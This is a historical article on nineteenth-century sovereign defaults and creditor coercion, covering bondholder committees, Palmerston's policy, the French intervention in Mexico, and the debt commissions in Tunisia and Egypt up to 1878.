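# Gunboat diplomacy and foreign control of defaulting states' finances

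## How foreign creditors tried to collect from states in the nineteenth century

Gunboat diplomacy is the use or threat of naval force to make a weaker government meet a demand. Between the 1860s and the 1930s, the demand was often for money. When a government failed to pay interest or principal on its foreign debt as promised (a sovereign default), its creditors' governments sometimes sent warships, occupied territory or put foreign officials in charge of the debtor's taxes. European powers did this in Mexico, Tunisia, Egypt, Greece and Venezuela, among other places, and the United States did it in the Caribbean.

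Most defaults ended without naval force or foreign control of the state's finances. The creditors, known as bondholders, were mainly private investors in London and Paris. They usually negotiated, often waited many years, and took a loss.

### How a state borrowed abroad

Governments that wanted foreign money usually borrowed from the public through an issuing house, a merchant bank such as Rothschild (Flandreau 2013, *Collective Action Clauses before they had Airplanes*). The issuing house advertised the loan, sold the bonds and passed the proceeds to the borrower after taking a commission. Each bond had a nominal value, say £100, which the state promised to repay, and a coupon, the yearly interest on that value. Investors in risky states seldom paid the full £100. The issue price was the amount they paid as a percentage of the nominal value.

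Suppose a state sells bonds with a nominal value of £1,000,000 and a 7 per cent coupon for £700,000, or 70 per cent of their nominal value. It owes £70,000 in interest every year, which is 10 per cent of the cash it received, and must still repay the full £1,000,000. If the issuing house keeps £20,000, the yearly cost rises to 10.3 per cent of what reaches the treasury. Many contracts also required a sinking fund, money the state set aside each year to buy back or redeem the debt. A sinking fund of 1 per cent would add £10,000 a year.

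Contemporaries disagreed about whether such terms had already compensated investors for the risk of default. In a Commons debate in July 1847, recorded in Hansard as *The Spanish Debt*, Lord George Bentinck denied it on behalf of the holders of Spanish bonds. He said investors had bought most of those bonds at about 65, while Britain had sold its own 3 per cent bonds at 60⅜ during the wars with Napoleon, so the price showed no special fear of Spain. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bond's price means little without its coupon. A 3 per cent bond bought at 60⅜ yields just under 5 per cent, while a 5 per cent bond bought at 65 would yield 7.7 per cent.

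Bonds were also traded, and their price collapsed when a state stopped paying. Bentinck read out a letter from a half-pay naval officer who had put his life's savings of £5,000 into Spanish bonds in 1836, then sold them bit by bit after the interest stopped. Whoever bought at those prices could profit from a settlement that came too late for the officer. Politicians who spoke for bondholders preferred to talk about widows and old soldiers. Flandreau (2020) argues in *Vulture Diplomacy* that the leading figures in these disputes were first-class speculators from the richest one per cent, not the gullible savers of the usual story.

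### What a pledge was worth

To attract buyers, a borrower often pledged a particular tax or duty, frequently the customs, and promised to use the proceeds first for that loan. In 1840 Lord Palmerston, Britain's foreign secretary for much of the 1830s and 1840s, instructed the British legation in Caracas that revenue equal to the interest on the debt no longer belonged to Venezuela and its neighbours, because the loan contract had "virtually alienated" it. In the 1847 debate he called debtor governments "only receivers in trust for the foreign creditor".

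Bondholders had no control over the revenue pledged to them. The debtor's own officials assessed the duty, collected it and decided where to send it, and a finance minister with unpaid troops would spend whatever cash was available. A mortgage lender can ask a court for the house, but no bondholder could ask a court for a customs house in a foreign port. Palmerston told the Commons that half of what the debtor states collected went astray on its way to the treasury, and that some 130,000 people in Spain lived by smuggling. He was angry when he gave these figures, and he had the second from someone else, but the weakness he described was real. A pledge became valuable when somebody outside the debtor's government controlled the collection, and the later schemes of foreign control were designed to achieve this.

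### Why bondholders could not sue

Sovereign immunity kept creditors from using the ordinary remedy for an unpaid debt, a lawsuit. Under this rule, nobody may sue a state, or seize its property, in another state's courts without its consent. Weidemaier and Gulati, in *Differing Perceptions*, call the older version of the rule absolute because it had no general exception for a state's commercial dealings. Courts began to make that exception only in the twentieth century.

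Two English cases show how far state immunity reached. In *Twycross v Dreyfus* (1877), summarised in Swarbrick's case digest *International* (2015), a creditor tried to get round immunity by suing people who acted for the foreign state instead of the state itself. The judge, Sir George Jessel, rejected the attempt, holding that the bonds were "engagements of honour" that no foreign court could enforce unless the issuing government agreed. Three years later the Court of Appeal ruled that a Belgian state ship, the *Parlement Belge*, was immune even though it did some commercial work, so a creditor could not simply seize a debtor state's ship when it entered an English harbour. Suing in the debtor's own courts was little better because, as Wynne and Borchard point out in *Foreign Bondholders Protective Organizations* (1933), the creditor had no effective way to collect even where a state permitted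 such suits. Creditors also could not take over the running of a state as they could with a bankrupt company.

### Committees and the stock exchange

Bondholders did have influence over a defaulting state's next loan. In February 1827 a group of them learned that a banker wanted to list a new Spanish security in London while Spain was in default on its loans of 1821 and 1822. They complained to the committee that ran trading in foreign stocks. The committee voted 8 to 3 not to recognize new bonds of any government that was in default on a loan raised in Britain and had not reached a satisfactory arrangement with its creditors. Four years later the stock exchange voted 13 to 7 to apply the rule to Portugal. A motion to repeal the rule failed in 1833 by 17 to 2.

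Investors could still trade an unlisted bond privately, but, as Flandreau explains, they then had no official price and no protection from the exchange. Until 1860 English law did not recognise forward bargains (agreements to buy or sell at a later date), but the exchange enforced them among its members under threat of expulsion. Without this protection and an official price, a new loan was hard to sell. By 1873 the exchange's rules required proof that "the general body of bondholders" had accepted a settlement. A state that wanted to borrow again therefore needed an organised group of creditors to settle with.

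Groups of bondholders existed from the 1820s, usually one for each debtor country. In November 1868 bondholders meeting in London agreed to create a permanent body, the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders. It registered as a corporation in 1873, and Parliament gave it a new constitution in 1898. In the procedure Wynne and Borchard describe, the governing council responded to a default by appointing a committee of experts for the country concerned. The committee negotiated with the debtor, and the council then recommended the terms to a general meeting, whose vote was not normally binding. Bondholders accepted by sending in their bonds for exchange or by cashing the first coupon under the new terms. Those who held out nearly always accepted in the end, because they had no means of enforcing the old bonds. The debtor state usually paid the Corporation's costs.

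The typical settlement was a conversion, in which creditors exchanged old bonds for new ones on different terms, often with less interest or principal. Some conversions were harsh on creditors. Bentinck complained that Spain had once paid its foreign creditors' overdue interest in new 3 per cent bonds, giving £100 of bonds for every £100 due, when £100 of those bonds sold for about £23. Spain's domestic creditors received £250 of bonds for every £100 due.

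Scholars disagree about whether the founding of the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders in 1868 changed much. Wynne and Borchard say the Corporation helped settle nearly every default that affected British investors. *The Corporation of Foreign Bondholders*, an International Monetary Fund paper, is also favourable, though it notes a few persistent failures. The average length of a default fell from 14 years between 1821 and 1871 to 6.3 years between 1871 and 1925, which looks like a success for the Corporation. Flandreau, who regards the 1827 rule as the turning point, replies that growing world trade may have given debtors their own reasons to settle faster. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, observe that the Corporation sometimes petitioned the British government to step in, so excluding debtors from the market was evidently not always enough.

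### Palmerston's circular

Diplomatic protection is the legal term for a government taking up its own citizen's claim against another state. Bentinck wanted it for the holders of Spanish bonds, who by his account held £46 million of a £78 million debt, most of which paid no interest. He cited Grotius and Vattel, the classic writers on the law of nations, to argue that one state may go to war to recover a just debt from another. He also argued that force was practical, because the revenues of Cuba and Puerto Rico, then Spanish colonies, would more than cover the interest, and the Spanish navy had only three ships of the line.

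Palmerston agreed that Britain had the right to enforce payment but declined to use it. He saw no advantage to Britain in encouraging loans to foreign governments, and he thought a promise to enforce them could draw the country into disputes over contracts its ministers had never seen. When prospective lenders had asked him whether Britain would back their claims, he had always answered that they lent at their own risk, and he said none of them had gone on to sign a contract. But he also warned debtor states that public opinion and Parliament might one day force a British government to insist on payment. Bentinck, apparently satisfied with the warning, withdrew his motion.

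In an 1848 circular, Palmerston set out Britain's policy on bondholders' claims against foreign states. The Argentine jurist Luis Drago reprints part of it in *State Loans in Their Relation to International Policy* (1907). Palmerston reasoned that a government entitled to seek redress for one citizen with an unpaid claim does not lose that right because the claimants are many and the sum is large. Whether to take up the bondholders' case was "simply a question of discretion with the British government", to be decided on British interests alone.

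Palmerston had used this discretion unevenly before he wrote it down. In 1840 his envoy told Venezuela that continued default might compel Britain "to interfere in a more active manner". Yet he refused when the Rothschilds asked him to forward a petition about Mississippi's debts. Pierre Lemieux's *The American States’ Debt Crisis of the 1840s* (2012), citing the historian Reginald McGrane, quotes his reason that buyers of foreign securities "do so at their own risk". Palmerston insisted that power had nothing to do with such choices, but Mississippi belonged to the United States, while Venezuela stood alone. The Spanish bondholders were still waiting in July 1856, when Hansard records another motion on their behalf, addressed to Palmerston as prime minister.

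Historians explain British restraint in different ways. Mitchener and Weidenmier report the common view that the Foreign Office stayed out of bond disputes unless it had strategic reasons to intervene. In *The Lost World of Sovereign Bankruptcy and the Future of Government Default*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Flandreau argues that Britain needed gunboats less because the stock exchange already worked as a kind of bankruptcy court for states. That may be part of the answer, but Palmerston's envoy threatened Venezuela thirteen years after the exchange adopted its rule. According to Wynne and Borchard, the French and German governments intervened for bondholders more readily than the British did.

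### Injury claims

Governments treated claims for injury or damaged property differently from bondholders' claims. Palmerston said in 1847 that no one would doubt Britain's duty to enforce redress if Spain violently seized the property of British subjects. A merchant cheated by a foreign customer should go first to the local courts, and his government would act if they denied him justice. On this view, bondholders, unlike the victims of a riot, had chosen to trust a foreign government in return for interest.

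Palmerston also made an exception for agreements that the British government had approved beforehand. In 1840 Britain gave Portugal two weeks to ratify a settlement with the Duke of Wellington and other British officers who had served Portugal. The Portuguese agreed to pay £341,755, including interest.

The best-known injury claim is that of David Pacifico, a British subject from Gibraltar whose property in Athens was damaged in anti-Semitic riots in 1847. Britain took up his case, and in 1850 the Royal Navy blockaded Greek ports over it and other grievances. According to *Lord Palmerston and the Civis Romanus Sum Principle* (2015), an article on the British government's history blog, everyone knew that the claims were exaggerated, and Palmerston backed Pacifico because he wanted a showdown with Greece on several other matters. A government could thus use an injury claim as a respectable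 reason for sending ships, and demand payment of unpaid bonds at the same time. Drago noted that Britain, Germany and Italy combined both kinds of claim against Venezuela in 1902. He and his fellow jurist Carlos Calvo became the best-known opponents of collecting such claims by force.

### The means of coercion

A creditor government that decided to act could choose among measures of increasing severity:

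1. A diplomatic protest was a written demand for payment, sometimes with a deadline, as in the note to Portugal.
2. In a naval demonstration, warships appeared off the debtor's coast to show what might follow. They did not need to fire.
3. A blockade stopped ships from entering or leaving the debtor's ports. It put pressure on the government by cutting off trade, but it also dried up the customs duties from which creditors hoped to be paid. Navies sometimes added the seizure of ships or the bombardment of coastal towns, and Venezuela suffered both in the blockade that began in December 1902.
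4. By seizing customs houses, a foreign force could collect the duties itself. Customs suited this purpose better than other taxes because importers paid them in a few ports, within range of a ship's guns.
5. A foreign commission made control of revenue last. In an international financial commission, delegates of several countries received or administered the pledged revenues, usually under an agreement that the debtor had signed under pressure. In a customs receivership, a foreign official collected the import and export duties and paid the creditors first.
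6. Under occupation, foreign troops held part or all of the country, and the occupying power could dictate its budget along with much else.

Governments did not always take these steps in order, and some stopped at the first. Mitchener and Weidenmier call military pressure or foreign fiscal control that followed a default a "supersanction", and they find it in a minority of the defaults between 1870 and 1913. Friedrich Martens, a Russian international lawyer whom Drago quotes, remarked that the great powers had never blockaded or bombarded one another in peacetime over such claims, though he thought it implausible that only small states broke their commitments.

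## Mexico, 1861–1867: a joint debt expedition becomes a French war

Britain usually distinguished between unpaid loans and injury claims. Some of Mexico's creditors got around this by persuading their governments to include both in the same diplomatic agreements. When Mexico suspended payment in July 1861, Britain, Spain and France sent a joint expedition to take over its customs houses. Britain and Spain withdrew in April 1862. France stayed for almost five more years, conquered much of the country and made an Austrian archduke emperor.

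### Mexico's debts in 1861

The largest debt was to the London bondholders. Mexico had borrowed about £6 million (30 million pesos) in London in 1824 and 1825 and had stopped paying by 1828. *Un siglo de deuda pública en México* (Ludlow and Marichal 1998) describes two conversions of the debt into new bonds, in 1830 and 1850. In the second, the bondholders received 2.5 million pesos from the money the United States paid Mexico after taking its northern territories in the war of 1846–1848, and they were left with bonds for about £10.2 million (51 million pesos) at 3 per cent. Civil war and an empty treasury kept them from collecting more in the 1850s.

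The default shut Mexico out of the London market, so its governments borrowed at home from some twenty or twenty-five merchant houses, paying 30 to 200 per cent a year and pledging the customs as security. These lenders often went unpaid too, and some turned their claims into convention debt, which Mexico promised a foreign government it would pay. A lender with a foreign passport, or with a partner who had one, could ask a European envoy for diplomatic protection. If Mexico defaulted on the resulting agreement, it broke its word to the envoy's government as well as to the lender. An American traveller remarked that anyone who could buy a foreign ambassador in Mexico "has made a fortune" (quoted by Juan Flores Zendejas and Felipe Ford Cole in a chapter of Pénet and Flores Zendejas's *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies*, 2021).

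The British convention of 1851 combined three older agreements into an acknowledged Mexican debt of 5 million pesos. One covered injury claims of 306,931 pesos. Another covered a loan of 2 million pesos made in 1840 by Montgomery, Nicod and Company, which supplied 920,000 in coin and the rest in old government paper. A Mexican minister said the paper had cost 14 per cent of its face value, in which case the lenders spent about 1.07 million pesos to become creditors for 2 million. The largest agreement covered 3.6 million pesos of defaulted tobacco bonds owned by a Mexican firm run by two naturalised Britons.

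The Spanish conventions came to 6.6 million pesos. They committed Mexico to pay compensation for property it had taken from Spanish missionaries in the 1820s and to repay debts of Spain's former colonial government in Mexico. France had the smallest claim, about 1.7 million pesos, made up of more than thirty items.

By one estimate, payments under the conventions took all of the customs revenue from Mexico's Pacific ports and 85 per cent of that from its Gulf ports. Customs duties were the federal government's main tax.

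### The Jecker bonds

France's most notorious claim came from bonds issued during a Mexican civil war. From 1858 to the end of 1860, Mexico had two governments, a Conservative one under Miguel Miramón and a Liberal one under Benito Juárez. Late in 1859, Miramón issued bonds with a face value of 15 million pesos to raise money for his army. He issued them through Jecker, Torre and Company, a Mexico City bank founded by the Swiss financier Jean-Baptiste Jecker.

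Holders of older government bonds could exchange them for the new ones by paying a cash fee. The encyclopedia entry *Jecker Bonds* puts the bank's fee at 15 per cent of the face value of each new bond, in return for which Jecker agreed to pay 3 per cent interest for five years. On the whole issue, the fee would have been 2.25 million pesos, the same as the interest he had promised, so the bondholders' own money would have covered his payments to them.

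Miramón's government received very little for the bonds. One account lists 619,000 pesos in cash and 368,000 in military clothing, a total of 987,000, or 6.6 per cent of the bonds' face value. Another gives 1.5 million pesos, or 10 per cent, half in cash and the rest in bonds, clothing and equipment. Even risky states could usually sell bonds in London for several times that percentage of face value.

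The bank failed in 1860, and the Conservatives lost the war that December. Juárez refused to recognise the bonds. Jecker was Swiss, so France had weak grounds for protecting him, but his partner was the Duc de Morny, half-brother of Emperor Napoleon III. France's minister in Mexico, Pierre Dubois de Saligny, worked closely with Morny and pressed Jecker's claim.

### From suspension to the Convention of London

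During the civil war both sides had taken foreigners' money. In 1860 Miramón seized 660,000 pesos set aside for the British bondholders. The Liberals took 1.1 million pesos at Laguna Seca, most of it the property of European merchants. They returned a third and promised to repay the rest with 12 per cent interest, but missed the deadline in June 1861.

Juárez had suspended payment on the London bonds in May 1861 but continued to pay the convention debts, presumably because he knew that defaulting on them was more dangerous. In July the treasury could no longer pay even those, and he suspended all payments on foreign debt for two years. Britain and France broke off relations.

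Saligny left Mexico without trying to repair the breach. The British minister, Sir Charles Wyke, stayed and negotiated an agreement with the Mexican foreign minister, Manuel María de Zamacona. Mexico would repay what Miramón had seized and admit British commissioners to its customs houses. It would pay the recognised debts at once from a loan that it hoped to obtain from the United States, secured by a mortgage on large areas of Mexican territory. The agreement would have let Britain supervise Mexican customs without sending a ship, but the Mexican congress rejected it, fearing that the country would lose the mortgaged land.

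On 31 October 1861 Britain, France and Spain signed the Convention of London. According to John Osborne's *In London, Britain, France, and Spain agree to a military intervention*, they planned to occupy Mexico's customs houses, beginning with Veracruz, to force the country to resume debt payments. A commission of three would distribute the money. The allies renounced any territory or special advantage and undertook not to interfere with the Mexicans' right to choose their form of government. A newspaper report headed *Mexico*, in the archive Papers Past, summarised this promise in January 1862. Yet the treaty also allowed the commanders to take whatever other action they thought necessary to achieve the common aim and protect Europeans, which a government could cite as authority to march inland.

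The allies invited the United States to join them. The United States had opposed new European interventions in the Americas since President Monroe's declaration of 1823, but its own civil war had begun in April 1861 and it could not spare the forces to stop this one. It stayed neutral and offered to cover Mexico's overdue payments. The allies refused, which suggests they wanted more than the overdue money.

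### The allies separate

Spanish troops landed at Veracruz in December 1861, and the British and French followed in January. Britain kept its force small, partly because it feared a clash with the United States. In February the allies agreed to negotiate with Juárez's government, which let their troops move inland from the fever-ridden coast during the talks.

The three governments had agreed which ports to take but not how much each could claim. Because all the claims would draw on the same customs revenue, any ally that inflated its own would leave less for the others. If the allies had divided the revenue in proportion to the original convention debts, France would have received about 13 per cent. Adding the Jecker bonds at face value would have raised its share to 59 per cent. Saligny insisted on the bonds, and the British and Spanish representatives would not support him.

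Britain, Spain and France also disagreed about Mexico's government. Britain and Spain wanted one that would sign an agreement and keep it, and they were willing to accept Juárez's. France was protecting Mexican exiles who had come to set up a monarchy. In April 1862, when it was clear that the French meant to overthrow Juárez, Britain and Spain withdrew. Britain signed its own treaty with Mexico on 28 April. UK Parliament's record *Additional Article to the Treaty between Great Britain and Mexico* covers a further article that Britain added on 22 May.

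The departure of Britain and Spain removed the two governments that had an interest in keeping the expedition to its original purpose. They could refuse to join a war of conquest, but they had already helped France land an army on the pretext of collecting debts.

### Maximilian's empire

The French attacked Puebla in May 1862 and lost. Napoleon III sent reinforcements, and in June 1863 his army entered Mexico City. Ludlow and Marichal put French strength at 30,000 men. Juárez retreated towards the northern border. An assembly of notables, formed under French occupation, offered the crown to Archduke Maximilian of Austria, who reached Mexico in May 1864.

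A French account among the diplomatic papers published by the US Office of the Historian traces the idea of the expedition to a despatch from Saligny. Napoleon had much larger ambitions than the payment of Saligny's claims. According to Hernández Elizondo (2025), in *México y Francia*, he wanted to recover the cost of the campaign, control Mexico politically and, in time, exploit its resources. He also hoped to trade with the Confederate states, which grew the cotton that French mills needed, and he would have recognised them if the North had been losing the war. (Historians still dispute the more general question of whether finance or strategy drove such interventions.)

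Maximilian's government never controlled the whole country. The republicans held out in the north and south and kept some of the customs houses, so importers faced separate duties from two governments. Ludlow and Marichal note that most of the Mexico City lenders who had turned their loans into convention debts supported the invasion. The merchants among them needed trade to recover, but the war made that harder.

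After the Union's victory in April 1865, Washington could press France to withdraw and could give Juárez more help. Prussia's growing power gave Napoleon another reason to bring his soldiers home, and in January 1866 he told Maximilian that they would leave. The last of them sailed in March 1867. Republican troops captured Maximilian at Querétaro in May and shot him on 19 June.

### What the creditors received

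The French claimants did best. Hernández Elizondo reports that the empire set aside 40 million francs for their old claims. At about five francs to the peso, this was 8 million pesos, nearly five times the debt in the French conventions. The empire also paid Morny's claim under the Jecker contract. The British and Spanish claimants had some prospect of payment too, since the imperial customs accounts described by Gil and Herrera (2013) in *El pensamiento liberal atlántico 1770-1880* include sums reserved for all three countries' conventions.

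Maximilian paid the French claims with new loans. He borrowed 174 million francs and then 110 million in 1864, and another 250 million in 1865. The total, 534 million francs or 107 million pesos, was about twice the debt to the London bondholders. He sold most of the bonds in Paris, so in effect French investors were paying French claimants, and the investors would be repaid only if the empire lasted. Some of the borrowing went into railways, bridges and submarine cables. Maximilian also gave himself a salary of 1.5 million pesos a year, almost as much as the entire original French convention debt.

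France also meant Mexico to pay for the war. In his agreement with Napoleon, made almost three years before the war ended, Maximilian promised at least 260 million francs (52 million pesos) towards the cost of the intervention. This was about thirty times what Mexico had owed under the French conventions in 1861. Even if the Jecker bonds are added to that debt at full face value, which a neutral court would probably not have done, the bill was three times the debt.

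In July 1866, with the empire nearly bankrupt, France made Maximilian assign it half of the revenue from his ports. By then the republicans were retaking the ports. When Juárez recovered Veracruz in 1867, its customs house was yielding almost nothing, because the war had ruined the revenue that the allies had come to collect.

Juárez refused to pay any of Maximilian's loans, arguing that a government imposed by a foreign army could not bind the republic. He also held that the European governments had ended their treaties with Mexico by recognising the empire. The convention debts therefore lost the diplomatic status that had made them valuable, and their holders had to deal with the Mexican treasury like any other creditor. In 1868 the French state partially compensated the French holders of the imperial bonds. Greenfield (2020), in *The Mexican Expedition of 1862–1867*, argues that the burden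 of the expedition discredited the way Napoleon's government raised money and soldiers, and so weakened France before its war with Prussia in 1870. Defeat in that war had other causes too, but the harm the Mexican debts did to France includes some of this damage. By one count, nearly 32,000 Mexican republicans died.

In 1864 the London bondholders accepted new bonds from Maximilian in exchange for their overdue interest, and Juárez accused them of helping to ruin the country. Mexico left their bonds unpaid after Juárez's victory, and the interest owed grew from £2.9 million in July 1867 to £5.4 million in 1876.

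The bondholders did not settle with Mexico until the presidency of Porfirio Díaz, who wanted foreign capital and could not raise a loan in London while the old bonds were in default. In 1886 his government agreed a conversion that recognised the bonds from the 1850 settlement in full but cut the claims for unpaid interest. Two years later it borrowed £10.5 million, chiefly through the Berlin banker Gerson von Bleichröder, and used part of the money to buy back the converted bonds at 40 per cent of their face value.

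## Tunisia and Egypt, 1869–1904: debt commissions followed by occupation

After Tunisia and Egypt defaulted, creditor governments pressed each country's ruler to hand his pledged revenues to an international financial commission, rather than landing troops first as they had in Mexico. Both countries formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire but ran most of their own affairs. They accepted the commissions without a war, but France occupied Tunisia in 1881 and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882.

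### Tunisia

Tunisia's ruler, the Bey, took his first foreign loan in 1863 to repay local lenders and reform his government and army. The Paris bank d'Erlanger sold 35 million francs (£1.4 million) of 7 per cent bonds, repayable over fifteen years and secured on the poll tax. Ali Coşkun Tunçer, in a chapter of Pénet and Flores Zendejas, reports that fees and charges took 14.5 per cent of the loan. The Bey received about 30 million francs and agreed to repay 65 million, including interest. He may still have thought this fair, since local lenders charged about 12 per cent a year.

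To raise the money, the Bey doubled the poll tax and extended it from the countryside to the towns, which set off a revolt in 1864. Britain, France and Italy sent warships to protect their subjects and put pressure on him, and his army eventually crushed the rebels. He borrowed another 25.9 million francs in 1865. By 1867 he owed £6.7 million. The payments due each year, about £1 million, exceeded his entire tax revenue, and he missed one that August.

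France proposed a financial commission under its own control. Britain and Italy insisted on taking part, and the three governments settled on joint supervision. The Bey consented in April 1868, and the commission took its final form in 1869. Its executive committee, made up of two Tunisian officials and a French treasury inspector, Victor Villet, managed the debt and the revenues. A control committee of two French, two British and two Italian members checked the executive committee's work, which required its approval.

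The commission put the debt at 121.6 million francs at the end of 1869 and proposed cutting it to 56 million. Local bankers and bondholders objected. Under the terms of March 1870, the Bey exchanged his old debts for a single reduced debt at 5 per cent and gave up 26 sources of revenue, which together yielded nearly 6.5 million francs a year. They included customs, the tobacco monopoly, stamp duty and taxes on olive trees. At 5 per cent, interest on 56 million francs would have been only 2.8 million a year, so the creditors had probably won back much of the proposed cut. A council of one Tunisian and four Europeans collected the money and accounted for it to the executive committee every quarter.

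Quarrels among the parties delayed the start of this work until March 1872, and Tunisian bonds recovered only after that. Hayreddin Pasha, the Tunisian statesman who headed the commission, became prime minister in 1873. Revenue rose, and the creditors received their interest on time. In January 1876 the Tunis correspondent of *The Times* boasted that "we pay our coupons regularly" and recommended the system to other debtors.

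France invaded Tunisia in the spring of 1881. Its stated reason was raids across the Algerian border, not the debt. Britain had been France's main rival there but lost interest after acquiring Cyprus in 1878. *The Economist* remarked that it did not matter to Britain who ruled the southern shore of the Mediterranean so long as Egypt was left alone. In May the Bey signed the Treaty of Bardo, which made Tunisia a French protectorate.

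The commission continued for three years after the invasion because Britain and Italy still had seats on it and their subjects still had their own consular courts. France removed the justification for foreign supervision by guaranteeing Tunisia's debt and setting up French courts. In 1884 the commission handed its work to a finance ministry under French control, which converted the old debt into guaranteed bonds. Two more conversions, in 1889 and 1892, helped reduce the debt and the interest on it. The ministry also lowered the poll tax.

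Tunçer concludes that the Tunisian and Egyptian commissions became obstacles to colonisation because each gave several powers a stake in a country that one of them wanted for itself. France's difficulty in getting rid of the Tunisian commission supports this conclusion. But the commission had also taken the Bey's best revenues and his freedom to borrow, so it is unlikely to have helped him resist France.

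### How Egypt's debt grew

In 1881 Egypt had about ten million people and Tunisia had 1.5 million, and lenders offered Egypt's ruler, the Khedive, far larger sums. When Ismail came to power in 1863, Egypt owed about £3.3 million. By 1876 it owed £68 million in long-term bonds and about £26 million in floating debt, the short-term bills and unpaid accounts that a government must keep renewing or repaying.

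In 1868 Ismail raised £11.9 million and promised not to borrow again anywhere for five years. He took out further loans in 1870 and 1872, as Bay (2024) notes in *Mısır’da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol*. He used bribes and expensive gifts in Istanbul to win the Sultan's permission to borrow freely. In 1873 he took out his largest loan, £32 million at 7 per cent, which would have cost almost £77 million over thirty years.

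Peasants paid for much of this. Lutsky (1969), in *Modern History of the Arab Countries*, a Soviet work hostile to European finance, says that the land tax rose from 40 to 160 piastres per feddan (about an acre) within a short period. Ismail also borrowed from landowners through the Mukabala law, which gave up future revenue for cash to cover the next few months. Anyone who paid six years' land tax in advance would have his tax halved from then on. A landowner who paid the full sum at once would save half a year's tax every year, a return of 8.3 per cent.

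Ismail spent money on railways, docks, bridges, sugar mills and irrigation, and about £16 million on the Suez Canal, but taxes covered most of his ordinary spending. A British official, Stephen Cave, calculated that between 1864 and 1875 Egypt raised £94.3 million in revenue and spent £97.2 million on administration, tribute to the Sultan and public works. Apart from the canal money, everything Egypt borrowed in those years went to interest and sinking funds.

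### The Cave mission and the default

The Ottoman government defaulted in October 1875, and lenders began to avoid Egypt as well. Ismail had some £22 million of floating debt to repay during 1876. In November 1875 he sold his shares in the Suez Canal company, about 45 per cent of the total, to the British government for £4 million. He also asked Britain for two officials to help reorganise his finances, hoping their presence would reassure the banks.

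The British government first sent Cave, its paymaster general, to investigate. Cave's main purpose was to gather economic and political intelligence, according to *İngiliz Belgelerine Göre Stephen Cave'in Mısır Özel Misyonu* (Bay, 2024), which draws on Foreign Office papers. Ismail did not want to open his books because other governments could then demand the same. He gave way when bankers would not lend until they had seen Cave's findings. As he had feared, France and Italy then pressed him to receive their own missions.

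Britain published Cave's report on 3 April 1876, and on 8 April Ismail suspended payment of his treasury bills. Bay accuses the British of turning a slow insolvency into a sudden one. The report may have hastened the default, but Ismail could not have avoided it much longer. By Bay's own figures, Egypt had £9.2 million of revenue in 1875 and only £1.4 million left after paying for administration and three of its loans.

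### The Caisse and the Goschen–Joubert settlement

On 2 May 1876 Ismail created the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission to receive the revenues pledged to his creditors. France, Austria and Italy chose commissioners. The British foreign secretary, Lord Derby, declined to choose one because he did not want to interfere in Egypt's internal affairs. A second decree, on 7 May, merged Egypt's debts into one of £91 million.

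The merger set French creditors against British ones. French banks held most of the short-term bills, while British investors held most of the long-term bonds. The decree gave bill holders a bonus when they exchanged their bills for the new debt, which left less for everyone else. According to an account on The Victorian Web, the London Stock Exchange stopped the plan. The Corporation of Foreign Bondholders then asked George Goschen, a politician whose family's bank had handled several of Egypt's loans, to negotiate better terms. He went to Cairo with a French banker, Joubert.

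Ismail accepted their scheme on 18 November 1876. It divided the debt into four parts:

- The Unified Debt, of £59 million, paid 6 per cent interest, with another 1 per cent for a sinking fund.
- New Preference Stock, of £17 million, paid 5 per cent from the receipts of the railways and the port of Alexandria.
- Loans of about £8.8 million, secured on the estates of Ismail and his family, went into a separate arrangement.
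- Three older loans, together about £4.3 million, received special terms because Ismail had borrowed them before his finances became desperate.

The four parts total £89 million, so the main debt fell from £91 million to £59 million mostly through relabelling, and the creditors had given up very little.

The scheme also created the Dual Control, under which a British controller-general supervised revenue and a French one supervised spending. A board of two Englishmen, a Frenchman and two Egyptians ran the railways and the port. The British government still would not nominate a commissioner for the Caisse, so Goschen nominated Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, who took up the post in March 1877.

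### What the Caisse could do

The Caisse had three powers that bondholders elsewhere lacked. It received the assigned revenues straight from the officials who collected them, before the treasury could spend the money. The government needed the Caisse's consent to raise a new loan or change an assigned tax. Any one of its commissioners could sue the government in the Mixed Courts.

These courts, which Egypt and the European powers had agreed to set up in 1875, heard civil cases involving foreigners. Foreign judges sat alongside Egyptian ones. The courts could hear claims against the government and Ismail's estates, so sovereign immunity gave Egypt little protection at home. Many suppliers and holders of unpaid bills won judgments, but the government said it had no money to pay them. The unpaid judgments then became a diplomatic matter, and Germany called for joint action by the powers.

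Ismail tried to bypass the Caisse in its first months. Its members noticed that customs receipts from Suez had fallen and that the port had a new customs director. After months of evasive answers, they made the government produce the former director. He told them that Ismail had ordered him to send the receipts to the palace, then had him arrested and banished to a remote part of Sudan when he refused. As long as Egyptians collected the taxes, the Caisse depended on officials whom the Khedive could punish.

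### A year's budget

The Victorian Web gives a rough budget for Egypt from the period just after the Goschen–Joubert settlement. It assumed revenue of £10.5 million:

| Use of the revenue | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 7.2 | 69% |
| Public administration | 1.3 | 12% |
| Army | 0.7 | 7% |
| Tribute to the Sultan | 0.7 | 7% |
| The Khedive and his household | 0.6 | 6% |

The revenue estimate of £10.5 million was too high because Goschen had relied on false accounts. For example, a third of the railways' reported annual earnings of £900,000 did not exist. Part of the missing third was the cost of special trains that Ismail's family and friends had signed for but never paid for. A later inquiry put Egypt's total revenue at about £9.1 million. If the creditors had still taken £7.2 million, the government would have had £1.9 million for everything else, instead of the £3.3 million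 in the budget.

The cuts fell on government employees, who by January 1877 had gone many months without pay. The commissioners of the Caisse paid their cashiers with their own money because they did not want hungry men handling large sums of cash. Egypt still spent nearly £1.6 million in 1877 buying back its bonds. The British consul-general, Lord Vivian, called this debt reduction an illusion because the government was running up at least as much in unpaid wages and bills.

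Even so, the revenue pledged to the Unified Debt came to £3.3 million in the year to July 1877, instead of the expected £4.8 million. Ismail admitted to Vivian that his officials were collecting taxes nine months or even a year ahead. Then the Nile flood failed, and by 1878 Upper Egypt had a famine. Alexander Baird, an Englishman who helped organise relief, described women and children begging from village to village and people eating refuse from the streets.

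About £2 million in interest fell due on 1 May 1878, but a month before, the Caisse had only £500,000. Its commissioners would have preferred a default to another round of early taxes, but the French government insisted that Ismail could pay. Britain joined France in demanding payment, apparently because it wanted French goodwill at the coming Congress of Berlin. Ismail sent two notoriously harsh pashas into the provinces with moneylenders, who bought the peasants' crops before the harvest. Baird reported cases in which peasants sold corn for 50 piastres a measure and delivered it a month later, when it was worth 120. The last of the money reached the Caisse a few hours before the deadline, with some of the coins still strung together as jewellery.

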